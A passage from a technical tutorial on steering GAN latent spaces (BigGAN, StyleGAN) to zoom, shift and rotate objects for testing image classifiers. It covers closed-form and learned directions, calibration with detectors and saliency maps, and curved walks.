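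Plumerault and colleagues separate the problem into two stages. They begin by building a collection of codes whose images show the same scene at several positions or sizes:

1. Draw a code z₀, generate its image, and choose a transformation, such as a shift to the right.
2. Divide the full transformation into ten equal increments.
3. Apply the first increment to the original image and search for a code whose image matches the result, starting the search at z₀.
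4. Apply two increments to the original image and search again, starting from the code just found. Continue up to the full transformation.
5. Repeat for many starting codes, then discard the tenth of the recovered codes whose images match their targets worst.

The increments keep each search short. When each step covers a tenth of the movement, the object usually still overlaps its target, so the search has a gradient to follow. Transforming the original image each time, rather than the reconstruction, also stops errors from building up in the targets.

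The comparison skips any area that the edit leaves undefined, as in Jahanian and colleagues' method. The search also limits the code's length to √d, the typical length of a code with d dimensions, because without this limit the images develop artefacts.

Discarding the worst tenth is meant to remove targets that the generator could not produce at all, which would distort the direction.

An ordinary pixel loss tends to recover blurry images, and Plumerault and colleagues explain why by splitting an image into waves of different frequencies. Fine texture consists of high frequencies. Suppose the target contains a wave of strength r and phase θ (its position along the image), and the generated image contains one of strength r̂ and phase θ̂. Their squared difference is

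r̂² + r² − 2r̂r cos(θ̂ − θ).

A generator's short code cannot specify the position of every blade of grass, so for fine texture θ̂ is effectively random. The cosine then averages to zero, leaving an average error of r̂² + r², which is smallest when r̂ = 0 and the image has no fine texture. The search therefore selects a smooth green surface over realistic grass in slightly the wrong place.

To fix this, they blur the difference between the two images before squaring it, usually with a Gaussian blur of 3 pixels. This reduces the penalty on fine texture, so the search can choose images that contain some. They tested it by reconstructing one ImageNet photograph from each of the 1,000 classes. The average LPIPS distance between photograph and reconstruction fell to 0.52, from 0.57 with ordinary squared error. The gain is modest and the reconstructions are still far from exact, but only the position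 and size need to be right for the next stage.

### Turning codes into positions

The next stage fits a formula to the recovered codes. Plumerault and colleagues assume that a property t, such as horizontal position, depends only on how far the code lies along one direction:

t = g(u · z), with ‖u‖ = 1.

The dot product u · z is the code's coordinate along u. The function g converts this coordinate into a position. This function always increases, but its graph need not be a straight line.

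For one simple case they derive g exactly. Suppose the object's horizontal position is uniformly distributed between −0.5 (the left end of its range) and 0.5 (the right end). The code comes from a Gaussian distribution, and u has length 1, so the coordinate s = u · z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The generator has to turn this bell-shaped distribution into a flat one. For an increasing function g, the rule for changing variables gives the density of t as

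φ(t) = N(s) / g′(s), where s = g⁻¹(t)

and N is the normal density. A uniform distribution over a range of length 1 has φ(t) = 1, so g′(s) = N(s). Integrating from 0, with g(0) = 0 because the middle coordinate should give the middle position, yields

g(s) = ½ erf(s/√2).

The error function erf rises steeply near zero and flattens at both ends. Increasing s from 0 to 1 moves the object by 34% of its range, the next step of 1 moves it by 14%, and the one after by only 2%. Codes near s = 0 are common, so small differences between them have to cover most of the positions, while the rare codes further out cover the positions near the edges.

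This matters for the straight walk, in which every code moves by αw. Under the same formula, moving a code by 1 shifts its object by 34% of the range if the code starts at s = 0, but by only 6% if it starts at s = 1.5. A classifier that handles the 6% shift and fails on the 34% shift may have failed because the object moved further, and this difference would not be visible if only α were recorded.

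Positions in photographs are not uniform, and their distribution is usually unknown. Plumerault and colleagues therefore let g consist of several straight segments and learn their slopes along with u. They never observe the position t itself, only the size δt of each edit, so they fit the differences:

δt = g(u · z_δt) − g(u · z₀), with g(0) = 0.

Here z_δt is the recovered code for an edit of size δt. Gradient descent adjusts u and g until the predicted differences match the known ones.

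### Choosing where the object goes

With g in hand, a tester can choose a position and compute the coordinate that should produce it. The change to the code is then

z − (u · z)u + su, where s = g⁻¹(t).

The first part of the formula removes the code's current coordinate along u, and the last part inserts the new one. Unlike adding a step, this should bring objects to the same position wherever they started. It works only on average, because the formula gives one curve for all codes and the measured positions scatter around it.

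The tester can use the same idea to give objects a chosen distribution of positions. For each code, the tester converts its coordinate s into a rank between 0 and 1 with the normal distribution's cumulative function, looks up the position with that rank in the chosen distribution, and applies g⁻¹ to get the new coordinate. Suppose g is the error function above and the tester wants positions spread evenly over the middle half of the range, from −0.25 to 0.25. A code at s = 1, which puts its object at 0.34, has rank 0.84. The position with that rank in the new distribution is 0.17, so the tester moves the code to g⁻¹(0.17) = 0.44.

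A test set made this way can contain as many objects on the left as in the centre, even if the generator usually puts the object in the centre. The fitted g also shows the generator's usual distribution of positions, which may reveal a bias in its training photographs.

Plumerault and colleagues tested the method on ten ImageNet classes, using a separate network to find the object in each image. Moving along the fitted directions controlled position and size fairly precisely. They then pooled the recovered codes from all ten classes and fitted one common direction for each property. These common directions also worked on ten classes they had not used for fitting. This result supports a shared vector better than the linearity proof does, though they chose classes with a definite object and avoided ones such as "beach".

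### What the directions reveal about the latent space

BigGAN sends different parts of its code to different layers, so the weights in u show which layers control the property. Plumerault and colleagues used a version whose code has 128 numbers, split into six parts. They added up the squared weights of u in each part. For position and size, the total was concentrated mainly in the first part, which enters the network at its coarsest layer, though vertical position was a partial exception.

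A quick way to check any learned direction for size or position is to see how much of its weight lies in the later parts of the latent vector. If much of it does, the direction may also change colour, texture or background.

They also measured how entanglement affects control, using β-VAEs. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has one network that compresses an image into a code and another that rebuilds the image from it. In a β-VAE, raising the setting β pushes the code's numbers to be more independent of each other, which usually reduces entanglement. They trained four β-VAEs on simple images of white shapes, with β set to 1, 5, 10 and 20, and moved each shape horizontally along its fitted direction. The higher β was, the less the measured positions scattered around the curve. The curve had the shape of the error function, as the derivation predicts for these images because their positions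 are uniformly distributed.

### Which method to use

No experiment compares the two methods on the same task. Plumerault and colleagues state that theirs gives more precise control, which is plausible because their model accounts for steps that move the object by different amounts. Their method requires ten searches for latent codes for every starting image, along with choices about the blur and the cut-off for bad matches. The method of Jahanian and colleagues requires one training run and very little programming.

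A directly learned vector is enough to test whether a classifier ever fails as an object grows or moves, as long as the tester measures the movement afterwards. Fitting u and g is worth the extra work when the test needs equal movements across images or a particular spread of positions.

Both methods need a program that can produce the target image, so neither can learn a direction that makes a dog sit down. *Enjoy Your Editing* (2021) still moves in a straight line through latent space, but it replaces the edited target with a network that scores the desired attribute. It adds one loss to keep the image realistic and another to keep the rest of it recognisable. This allows more kinds of tests, but errors in the scoring network affect the direction.

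A tester who doesn't need to know what caused an error may not need a learned direction. In *Generative Models as a Data Source for Multiview Representation Learning*, Jahanian, Puig and colleagues (2021) used latent moves to create varied training images for a vision model. Small random moves led to an ImageNet accuracy of 42.6%, slightly above the 41.8% from learned zooms, shifts, rotations and colour changes. The experiment concerned training rather than testing, but it suggests that a learned direction is mainly useful for naming the cause of an error, such as the object being small.

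### Signs of a bad direction

The most misleading fault is a direction that barely changes the image, because a classifier would easily pass a test in which the object has hardly moved. Jahanian and colleagues could not get large shifts from Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN. Comparing a few generated images with their edited targets exposes the problem. Some undershoot is normal for a straight walk, but the object should clearly move and keep moving as the step size increases.

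A walk can also change properties other than the intended one, so a classifier's error may come from the intended change or from a side effect. In Progressive GAN, the zoom direction also changed the lighting. In StyleGAN, zooms and shifts did not preserve the object's exact shape. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues compared four zoom walks on Labradors in BigGAN, and all four also moved the dog sideways, with average shifts ranging from 1% to 10% of the image width.

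Random directions make a useful control. When Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues tried some in BigGAN, each one changed several properties at once, such as size, location and pose. If a learned zoom vector isolates zoom no better than a random vector of the same length, training has probably failed.

A direction can also work for some classes but not others. Plumerault and colleagues learned a brightness direction that did not work properly for several classes, probably because the training set had no dark photographs of them. An average over all classes would hide this, so it helps to look at a few walks from every class in the test.

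## Computing directions from the generator's weights

Learning a direction from edited images requires running the whole generator thousands of times. For zooms and shifts, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues replaced this training with a formula that uses only the weights of the generator's first layer. Related calculations produce many directions without being given a target transformation, so a person must then check which ones change the object's pose or size.

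### Transforming the first grid

BigGAN's first layer outputs a 4 × 4 grid, which the later layers turn into a picture. Each cell's position in the grid corresponds to a position in the picture, so moving the grid's contents one cell to the right should shift the picture right by about a quarter of its width, while the later layers adjust the details to fit. The method looks for a change to the latent code that alters the grid in nearly this way.

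The formula needs these symbols, with all the grid's values written as one long list:

- z is the part of the code that enters the first layer.
- W is the layer's weight matrix and b is its bias, a fixed list of numbers, so the grid is Wz + b.
- P is the matrix that transforms the grid, for example by moving every value one cell to the right.
- D is a diagonal matrix that says how much each grid value counts. A shift to the right leaves the first column with nothing to copy, so D is 0 there and 1 elsewhere.
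- I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and W′ is W transposed.
- q is the latent direction to find.

Moving the code by q gives the grid W(z + q) + b, and transforming the original grid gives P(Wz + b). The best q minimises the average squared difference between them:

min over q: E‖D(W(z + q) + b − P(Wz + b))‖².

The expression inside the norm is the sum of D(I − P)Wz, which varies from code to code, and D(Wq + (I − P)b), which does not. Codes average to zero, so the cross term between the two parts also averages to zero. That leaves

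E‖D(I − P)Wz‖² + ‖D(Wq + (I − P)b)‖².

Only the second term contains q, and minimising it is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives W′D²(Wq + (I − P)b) = 0, and therefore

q = (W′D²W)⁻¹W′D²(P − I)b.

Here (P − I)b is the change that the transformation would make to the bias grid. The rest of the formula gives the change in the latent code that comes closest to producing it.

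To zoom in, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues used a P that doubles the size of the grid's contents by repeating cells. To zoom out, they used a P that keeps every second cell. They ran an object detector on images from 100 ImageNet classes and found that the objects' sizes and positions changed much as they did with the vectors Jahanian and colleagues had trained.

The formula does not apply to StyleGAN. StyleGAN starts from the same grid for every image, so it has no matrix W that turns the code into a layout.

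### A worked example

Suppose the grid has three cells in a row and the code has two numbers. The rows of W are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first number raises cells one and two together, and the second raises cell three. The bias b = (0, 1, 0) puts an object in the middle of the average picture. The aim is to shift the object one cell to the right, ignoring the first cell.

The shift turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1), so (P − I)b = (0, −1, 1). With the first cell ignored, W′D²W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and W′D²(P − I)b is (−1, 1), so the direction is q = (−1, 1). Adding q to the code adds Wq = (−1, −1, 1) to the grid, which changes the bias grid from (0, 1, 0) to (−1, 0, 1). Cells two and three now match the shifted grid, and the −1 is in the ignored first cell.

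The formula for q contains b but not z, so adding q changes every image's grid in the same way. For example, the code (1, 0) has the grid (1, 2, 0). A true shift would put 1 and 2 in the last two cells, but adding q puts 1 and 1 there. If both numbers in the code have variance 1, adding q reduces the average squared error from 4 to 2. No single vector can remove the remaining error of 2, because it comes from the term that does not contain q.

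Because q moves the average layout, an image whose object is far from its usual place still gets the change that suits an object in that place. A real generator also has far less freedom than the one in the example. In a BigGAN for images 128 pixels wide, the first grid has 4 × 4 × 1,536 = 24,576 values, but the part of the code that controls it has only 20 numbers.

### Why the formula is not used for rotation

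In their appendices, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues apply the formula only to zoom, horizontal shift and vertical shift. They found rotation only among the directions they computed without specifying a transformation.

A tester could write a P that rotates the 4 × 4 grid, but the grid is too coarse for moderate angles. A 15-degree turn moves the centres of the four middle cells by less than a fifth of a cell, and those of the corner cells by just over half a cell. Moving a cell's values also doesn't rotate the edges and textures they encode. Neither rearranging the cells nor warping the image can show an object's hidden side.

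### Directions that change the grid most

Moving the code by αv changes the first grid by αWv, whatever the starting code. This makes it easy to compute the directions that change the grid most. The first is the vector v of length 1 for which ‖Wv‖ is largest, and each later one makes ‖Wv‖ as large as possible among vectors of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones. These are the right singular vectors of W, and the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix routine, computes them all at once.

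Shen and Zhou (2020) use the same principle in their SeFa method, described in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*. Maximising ‖Wv‖² while holding the length of v at 1 leads to W′Wv = λv, so the directions are the eigenvectors of W′W, ranked by eigenvalue λ. For StyleGAN, they apply this to the matrices that turn the code into styles, and can choose which layers to include.

In the worked example, W′W has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The strongest direction is (1, 0), which raises cells one and two together, and the other is (0, 1), which raises cell three. The shift (−1, 1) combines both directions. A transformation that a tester has in mind can therefore be spread over several singular vectors, and the strongest vector may produce a change that has no name.

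In practice, many of the strong directions have a clear meaning. In a StyleGAN model of cars, Shen and Zhou found that directions from the first layers tended to rotate the car, while those from later layers changed its shape and those from still later layers changed its colour. They showed ten people the effects of the 50 leading directions from the first two layers. The viewers counted ten directions with an obvious effect and ten with a recognisable meaning.

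Shen and Zhou also checked a pose direction numerically, in a Progressive GAN model of faces. They moved 2,000 faces along it and scored each one before and after with a network trained to recognise facial attributes. The pose score changed by 0.51, and the scores for gender, age and glasses changed by 0.11 or less. A direction fitted with labelled images changed the pose score by 0.53, so labels made little difference for pose. Labels did make a difference for glasses, for which SeFa found no separate direction. Shen and Zhou attribute this to glasses changing too little of the image to rank highly. The same could happen to any movement that is rare in the training photographs.

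### Principal components

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) ranks directions by sampling instead. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For StyleGAN, it draws a million codes, converts each to its w, and applies PCA to the results.

BigGAN's codes vary equally in every direction, so PCA on them would not single out any directions, and two more steps are needed. GANSpace applies PCA to the first layer's output, then uses linear regression to find the code direction that corresponds to each component. Because this layer is linear, with infinitely many samples this method would give the singular vectors of W. *OptGAN* (2022) similarly describes SeFa as nearly the same as PCA on the weights.

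Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found that GANSpace's directions for BigGAN, computed from a finite sample, overlapped and often had the same effect. Moving three units along one of GANSpace's first 50 directions changed the image by an average LPIPS of 0.033, compared with 0.054 for the singular vectors. There is therefore little reason to use sampling to find directions for BigGAN's first layer.

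GANSpace is more useful for showing which components to search. In every model it tested, large changes of viewpoint and layout were confined to roughly the first 20 components. In BigGAN, component 0 was a shift and component 6 was a zoom. GANSpace computed both from images of huskies, and both had the same effect in the other classes it tested.

The StyleGAN2 model of faces had components for head rotation but none for shifting the face, because the training photographs were all aligned. One of these components changed gender as well as rotation. Applying it to only the first three layers produced a fairly pure rotation. Restricting the layers doesn't always work, since StyleGAN2's coarse layers also control gender, according to *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025). Rotating a dog in GANSpace also often opened its mouth, probably because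 the two are correlated in photographs of dogs.

### Learning directions that are easy to tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, train a set of directions together with a second network, the reconstructor. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a code z, pick one of the directions at random, and pick a step size between −6 and 6.
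2. Generate one image from z and another from the moved code.
3. Show both images to the reconstructor, which predicts the direction and the step size, then adjust the reconstructor and the directions to reduce its errors.

Two directions that both enlarge and darken the object are hard to tell apart, so training pushes each direction towards a different effect. When training did not also include predicting the step size, some directions were easy to recognise but useless, because they turned every image into the same picture.

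For BigGAN they learned 120 directions and asked eleven people with a background in machine learning to judge them. The judges rated 69% (about 83) as interpretable and classed 45% of these as geometric, meaning zoom, shift or rotation. They rated 66% of the individual axes of the latent space as interpretable, but only 17% of these were geometric. This gives about 37 geometric directions from training and 13 from the axes. Random directions would give about 19 in a set of the same size, all zooms. The learned directions therefore help a tester by providing shifts and rotations, although some of the 37 may be near-duplicates, which Voynov and Babenko often saw when they learned many directions.

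### Single style channels

In StyleGAN2, a tester can also change one style channel at a time, as Chen and colleagues do in their classifier test. Wu and colleagues found channels for a chosen attribute from 10 to 30 example images. They ranked the channels by how far and how consistently the examples' style values differed from the average for all generated images.

Changing single channels works well for local details but helps little with zoom or pose. Wu and colleagues searched for channels that affect one region of the picture and found barely any in the early layers, which determine layout. In the car model, most of the local channels controlled windows or wheels. The team tried to match 26 facial attributes to channels, but pose was not among them. Broad attributes such as "young" had no clean channel of their own, and the team left directions that combine several channels to future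 work.

### Finding pose or size in a list

An unnamed direction has no unit, and its sign is arbitrary, so a positive step may make the object larger or smaller. Some of the work of naming it falls to a person. The procedures in these papers combine into a practical routine:

1. Start with the 20 or so strongest directions, and with the early layers where the generator allows a choice.
2. For each direction, generate rows of images from about ten different codes, moving both ways from each starting image.
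3. Ask the two questions that Voynov and Babenko put to their judges: does the direction do the same thing for every code, and does it change a single property that is easy to name?
4. Confirm the answer with a measurement. An object detector's bounding box gives size and position, but orientation needs a network that estimates pose.
5. Name the direction and note which sign enlarges the object or turns it to the left.

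Härkönen and colleagues built an interface for this, with a slider for each component and settings for the first and last layer it affects. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, can shorten the list of directions. In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) group StyleGAN2 channels with similar effects and use such a model to discard the groups without a clear meaning. They note that a person can do this instead.

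### What each method costs

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues timed four methods on BigGAN-deep for images 512 pixels wide.

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching edited images (Jahanian and colleagues) | 40 minutes per direction | One named direction |
| GANSpace | 14 hours | A full set of unnamed directions |
| Voynov and Babenko | 10 hours | A full set of unnamed directions |
| Singular vectors of W | 327 milliseconds | A full set of unnamed directions |

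The GANSpace figure is uncertain. Härkönen and colleagues report about 1.5 hours for the same generator on a high-end desktop computer, and two minutes for StyleGAN. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found that the regression was the slowest stage, so different hardware or settings at that stage could explain much of the gap.

These times don't include inspecting the directions to see what each one changes. Training separate vectors for zoom, horizontal shift and vertical shift takes two hours, which is short enough for most testers, and nobody has to identify what each vector does. Speed matters more to someone comparing many generators.

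### Which route to use

For zoom and shift in BigGAN, the closed-form q is the best starting point because the tester specifies the transformation in advance, and the calculation needs no training images and almost no time. If the objects barely move, or move by very different amounts, the tester can next try a vector learned from edited images. A learned vector is also the better choice for StyleGAN.

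For 3D orientation, the unnamed directions computed from the weights are more promising than a vector learned from the billboard edit of Jahanian and colleagues, because they don't depend on a program that can draw the turned object. The tester should look for a pose direction in the early layers and check it with a pose estimator. For flat rotation, image warps are still better.

Recent work extends the search to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise over many steps. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (Anand, Vali and colleagues, 2025) applies the SeFa idea to the attention layers, which relate distant areas of the image. The method adds up W′W for three of a layer's weight matrices and uses the leading eigenvectors of the sum as directions. This takes 3 seconds and needs no sample images. In models of cats, cars and rooms, the leading directions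 changed pose and shape. The only evidence for pose is example pictures, because the measurements cover only facial attributes such as age and expression.

Sun and colleagues keep StyleGAN2's channels as the controls and train a network to make the same changes in a diffusion model, which reproduces real photographs more faithfully. The available changes are still only those the channels provide. Principal components still mix properties in newer systems. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) applied PCA to the codes that represent a person's identity, and the overall directions often changed several parts of the face together.

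These papers give a tester who already uses a diffusion model a quick way to look for pose directions. None of them includes a formula like q, which takes a named zoom or shift and returns its direction.

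## Measuring the movement and setting its range

The step size α is only a distance in latent space. Even a vector trained on exact edits produces smaller changes than those edits, and the same step moves images of some classes much further than others. A tester therefore has to measure the movement in the images and then decide where each walk should end. Diffusion models have the same problem. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradual image changes, raising the weight of a control increased the measured change in only 73% of cases.

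### Calibrating with a detector

Jahanian and colleagues measured zooms and shifts with MobileNet-SSD v1, a lightweight object detector. In each generated image, they kept the box that the detector gave the highest probability for the intended class. They measured the object's size as the box's area divided by the image's area, and its position as the coordinates of the box's centre divided by the image's width and height.

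Area grows with the square of the zoom. If a dog's box covers 20% of the picture before the step and 45% after it, the box is 2.25 times as large in area, but the dog is only 1.5 times as tall and wide.

To calibrate a direction, a tester can generate images from a few hundred codes per class, move them all by the same series of steps, and plot the measured size or position against α. The curve shows which step gives a chosen average movement in that class, and the scatter around it shows how much individual images differ. Better still, the tester can record the measured movement of every image and use α only to produce that movement.

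The detector has several weaknesses:

- It recognises only some ImageNet classes, so Jahanian and colleagues left the others out of their averages.
- It can lose the object. On a StyleGAN face model, a face detector found no faces at some zoom levels. If the images without a box drop out of the average, the remaining ones make the walk look better than it is, so the tester should also record the share of images with a detection.
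- It sees only what is inside the frame. Suppose an object 40% as wide as the image moves from the centre until a quarter of it is outside. Its true centre has moved by 40% of the width, but the centre of the visible part has moved by 35%.
- Its box cannot grow beyond the image. Once a dog's face fills the frame, the area stops rising whether or not the generator is still zooming in.

A simple check is to shift ordinary photographs by a known number of pixels and see whether the boxes move by the same amount.

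### Calibrating with a saliency map

Plumerault and colleagues used a saliency model, a network that marks the pixels belonging to the most prominent object, whatever its class. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Find the direction u for the chosen property.
2. Draw latent codes at random.
3. Replace each code's coordinate along u with a chosen value t, and generate images for a range of values.
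4. Measure the property in every image. Position is the average position of the salient pixels, and size is their share of the image.
5. Compute the standard deviation of the measurements at each t.

The standard deviation shows how precisely the direction controls the property.

The saliency method covers more classes than the detector, but it still needs a distinct object, which rules out classes such as "beach". It also appeared to fail when the object covered almost the whole image, which Plumerault and colleagues attribute to the saliency model rather than the direction. A saliency map also has no class label, so in a picture of a dog with a ball it might mark both.

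Neither instrument measures rotation. The box around a bottle widens when the bottle tilts, but the box around a ball stays the same however the ball turns. To measure a turn in depth, the tester needs a pose estimator trained on the object's class.

### When one change brings another

In many photographs a small dog can be anywhere in the frame, while a large one is usually in the middle. BigGAN reproduces this pattern, so a dog that grows along a zoom walk tends to drift towards the centre. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues call this a second-order dataset bias, which is a link between two properties in the training photographs.

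To measure the coupling, the tester should record size, horizontal position and vertical position for every image, even when only one of them is supposed to change. Averaging absolute shifts reveals coupling that a signed average can hide, because dogs on the left move right and dogs on the right move left, so their signed shifts cancel out.

Some shift is correct, however, because off-centre objects move outward when a camera zooms in on the middle of a scene. A dog whose centre is 10% of the image width from the middle should be 20% away after a twofold zoom. This can be checked by plotting each object's final distance from the centre against its starting distance. The slope is 2 for a true twofold camera zoom, 1 if the object grows in place, and less than 1 if it moves towards the centre.

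Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues compared four zoom walks for Labradors. In three of them, the dog shifted sideways by 6% to 10% and ended up covering 80% to 85% of the image on average. The fourth, designed to avoid coupling, shifted the dog by only 1% and ended with it covering 76%. Nearly all of the sideways drift was therefore avoidable, though the dog ended up slightly smaller. The researchers chose Labradors and nine other classes because the coupling was strong there, so these figures are weak evidence about a typical class.

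### How far BigGAN can move an object

In unmodified BigGAN images, the object's centre is most often in the middle of the frame. Jahanian and colleagues could move this most common position to anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. A test based on these walks therefore covers roughly the middle 40% of the frame and provides little evidence about objects near the edges.

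They used FID to find where the images became less realistic. For vertical shifts, FID rose sharply once the requested shift passed 150 pixels, and the objects' positions also stopped separating. For zooms, it rose once the zoom factor passed eight in either direction. The vectors were trained only on zooms of up to four times, so the images stayed fairly realistic at twice the trained range. Zooming in and zooming out affected FID by different amounts, so each needs its own limit.

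These limits apply to the requested change. Requesting an eightfold zoom does not necessarily make the object eight times larger, and the measured size grew less with each further increase in α. The limits are also averages over classes, and some classes reach their own limits much earlier.

### Walks that stall and walks that turn unrealistic

A walk can fail because the object stops changing or because the images stop looking real. When Jahanian and colleagues zoomed in on a Persian cat, the cat eventually stopped growing. When they zoomed out, it eventually stopped shrinking and the image became unrealistic. They could move a lorikeet up and down somewhat before its image became unrealistic, but they could not rotate a pizza at any step size they tried.

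A stalled walk makes the classifier look too good, because it keeps passing on nearly the same picture. But the classifier looks too bad if the walk is unrealistic, because it may fail on a distorted cat that would never appear in a photograph.

To detect stalling, Jahanian and colleagues computed the LPIPS distance between the images at consecutive steps, for 1,000 images from random classes. For zooms and shifts, the distance was largest near the starting image and fell as the walk went on. For flat and 3D rotation, the images kept changing at a steady rate. LPIPS registers any visible change, so the distance can stay high even when the picture isn't turning. A low distance is therefore a good sign of a stall, but confirming that the intended movement is taking place requires measuring size, position or angle.

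Stalling also needs a separate check from FID, because a stalled walk can have an excellent FID. If a cat stays the same size during a zoom but still looks like a normal cat, FID will not show that the test is no longer measuring how the classifier responds to size.

### Why some classes move further than others

Jahanian and colleagues suspected that a generator can change a property only as far as that property varies in the training photographs. Their colour vector, for example, could turn a red sports car blue but could not recolour a fire engine, and nearly all the fire engines in the training set are red.

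They tested the idea for brightness, position and size in 100 random classes. For each class k they moved 200 images by a large step in each direction and took the difference between the two averages:

Δμₖ = μₖ(+α*) − μₖ(−α*).

The step α* was the same for every class and small enough to keep FID below 22. Δμₖ was compared with the standard deviation of the same property in the class's real photographs. Robins appear at similar sizes in ImageNet, and the zoom vector changed their size only a little. It changed the size of laptops, which appear at many sizes, much more.

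| Property | Correlation, straight walks | Correlation, curved walks |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Vertical position | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Size | 0.37 | 0.60 |

All of these relationships are statistically significant, but those for straight walks are weak. Their squared correlations show that a linear fit accounts for only about 8% of the differences between classes for horizontal position, 14% for size and 15% for vertical position. Errors in the detector's boxes probably lower these figures somewhat. Still, the variety of the photographs is a poor guide to the range of any one class, so the tester has to measure each class separately.

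A correlation also can't show that variety is the cause. The group's experiment with handwritten digits is better evidence, because adding shifted, enlarged and rotated digits to the training set widened the generator's range. Pizza fits the explanation less well, since people photograph round pizzas from every side. Perhaps the generator doesn't have to represent the angle of something that looks much the same whichever way it faces.

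### Why a straight line leaves the familiar region

A straight walk eventually fails even in a class with plenty of variety, because it reaches codes that the generator hardly ever received in training. Nearly all codes with 128 numbers lie in a thin shell around the centre, at a distance of about √128, or 11.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

Moving a code z by a distance s along a direction v of length 1 gives

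‖z + sv‖² = ‖z‖² + 2s(z · v) + s².

The middle term is zero on average, because a random code is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction. A step of 3 therefore gives a length of √(128 + 9), or 11.7, which is still typical of a random code. A step of 6 gives 12.8, and a step of 11.3 gives 16, more than six standard deviations above the usual length.

A step of the same size is more extreme if it falls within a short part of the code. In BigGAN, the directions for size and position have most of their weight in the first chunk, which has only 20 numbers. This chunk has a typical length of √20, or about 4.5, and the standard deviation of its length is about 0.7, almost the same as for the full code.

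| Step | New length, 128 numbers | Standard deviations above typical | New length, 20 numbers | Standard deviations above typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 11.3 | 16.0 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |

A tester who checks only the length of the whole code would accept a step of 6, even though the first layer then receives an input far outside those it was trained on. A learned vector w may also not have length 1, and then the distance moved is α‖w‖, not α.

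Even checking the length of the right chunk is a lenient test. Only about one code in 740 has a coordinate z · v above 3, and about one in a billion above 6. A step of 6 from a typical code therefore makes the generator produce something it almost certainly never produced in training, whatever the code's length.

Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) show in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* that a typical length is not enough for a code to produce a realistic image. They made codes in which every number had the same value and scaled them to the most likely length. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, failed to produce a proper image from these codes. Ordinary random codes rescaled to the same length produced realistic images.

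### Paths with an end point

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues propose curved walks that stop by themselves. The first kind, which they call a Neumann trajectory, multiplies the code by a matrix M before adding the direction q:

zₙ₊₁ = Mzₙ + q.

Here z is the part of the code that enters the first layer, and q is the direction they compute from that layer's weights. M is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in z by its own factor. The best factor for the i-th number is

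Mᵢᵢ = (wᵢ′D²Pwᵢ) / (wᵢ′D²wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the i-th column of the weight matrix W, P applies the zoom or shift to the first grid, and D leaves out cells with nothing to copy. The column wᵢ is the pattern that the i-th number adds to the grid. If the pattern looks much the same after the zoom or shift, Mᵢᵢ is close to 1 and the number keeps its value. If the pattern no longer overlaps with its old position, Mᵢᵢ is close to 0 and the number's old value soon disappears.

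When every factor lies between −1 and 1, which the team found to be the case in practice, the walk converges to

z∞ = (I − M)⁻¹q.

For a single number with M = 0.8 and q = 1, a walk from 0 goes through 1, 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95 and approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The steps shrink, so equal numbers of steps can cover different distances. To divide each step into N smaller ones, the tester replaces M with M^(1/N) and q with (I + M^(1/N) + … + M^((N−1)/N))⁻¹q. With N = 2, M becomes 0.894 and q becomes 0.528, and two of the smaller steps lead from 0 to 1, as one original step did.

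The end point does not depend on where the walk started. All images there have the same first-layer code, but they still differ because the walk leaves the later parts of the code and the class label unchanged. With M = 0.8, five steps reduce the difference between two starting codes to about a third. A test near the end point therefore repeats similar layouts with different colours and textures, so extra images add less information than the same number of images with more varied layouts.

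The second kind is a great circle, the shortest route between two points on a sphere. It keeps the code's length constant:

zₙ = ‖z₀‖ (u cos(nΔ + θ) + v sin(nΔ + θ)).

The vector v is the direction scaled to length 1, and u is the part of the starting code perpendicular to v, also scaled to length 1. The code starts at angle θ, and each step rotates it by Δ. The walk ends at 90 degrees, where the code is ‖z₀‖v. The walk works with any direction, including a learned one, and its steps stay equal in length.

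As the coordinate along v grows, the other numbers in the code have to shrink. In a code of 128 numbers, moving the coordinate from 0 to 3 means turning the code by 15 degrees, which shrinks the other numbers to 96% of their size. In a chunk of 20 numbers, the same move takes a turn of 42 degrees and shrinks the others to 74%. Some of these numbers place the dog to one side, so the dog also moves towards the centre as they shrink.

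To prevent this, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues let only one other direction change. They choose a reference direction v_ref with as little visible effect as possible, and walk along a small circle:

zₙ = z⊥ + r (v_ref cos(nΔ + θ) + v sin(nΔ + θ)).

Here z⊥ is the part of the code at right angles to both directions, and it stays fixed. The length of the remaining part is r, and θ is now the starting angle between the two directions. This walk moved Labradors sideways by only 1%. Its range is short because the coordinate along v can never exceed r, which is the length of a vector of just two Gaussian numbers and averages 1.25. The choice of v_ref also matters. When it was a rotation direction, the zoom became weaker and the object turned strongly.

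After five steps, the team's curved zooms and shifts had a lower FID than straight ones, but their effects were slightly weaker. Over short distances, the straight walks often stayed closer to the original picture. Straight walks are therefore better for small movements, and curved walks for large ones.

### Truncation

Truncation starts the walk from a more typical code. In StyleGAN, it moves w towards the average code w̄:

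w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

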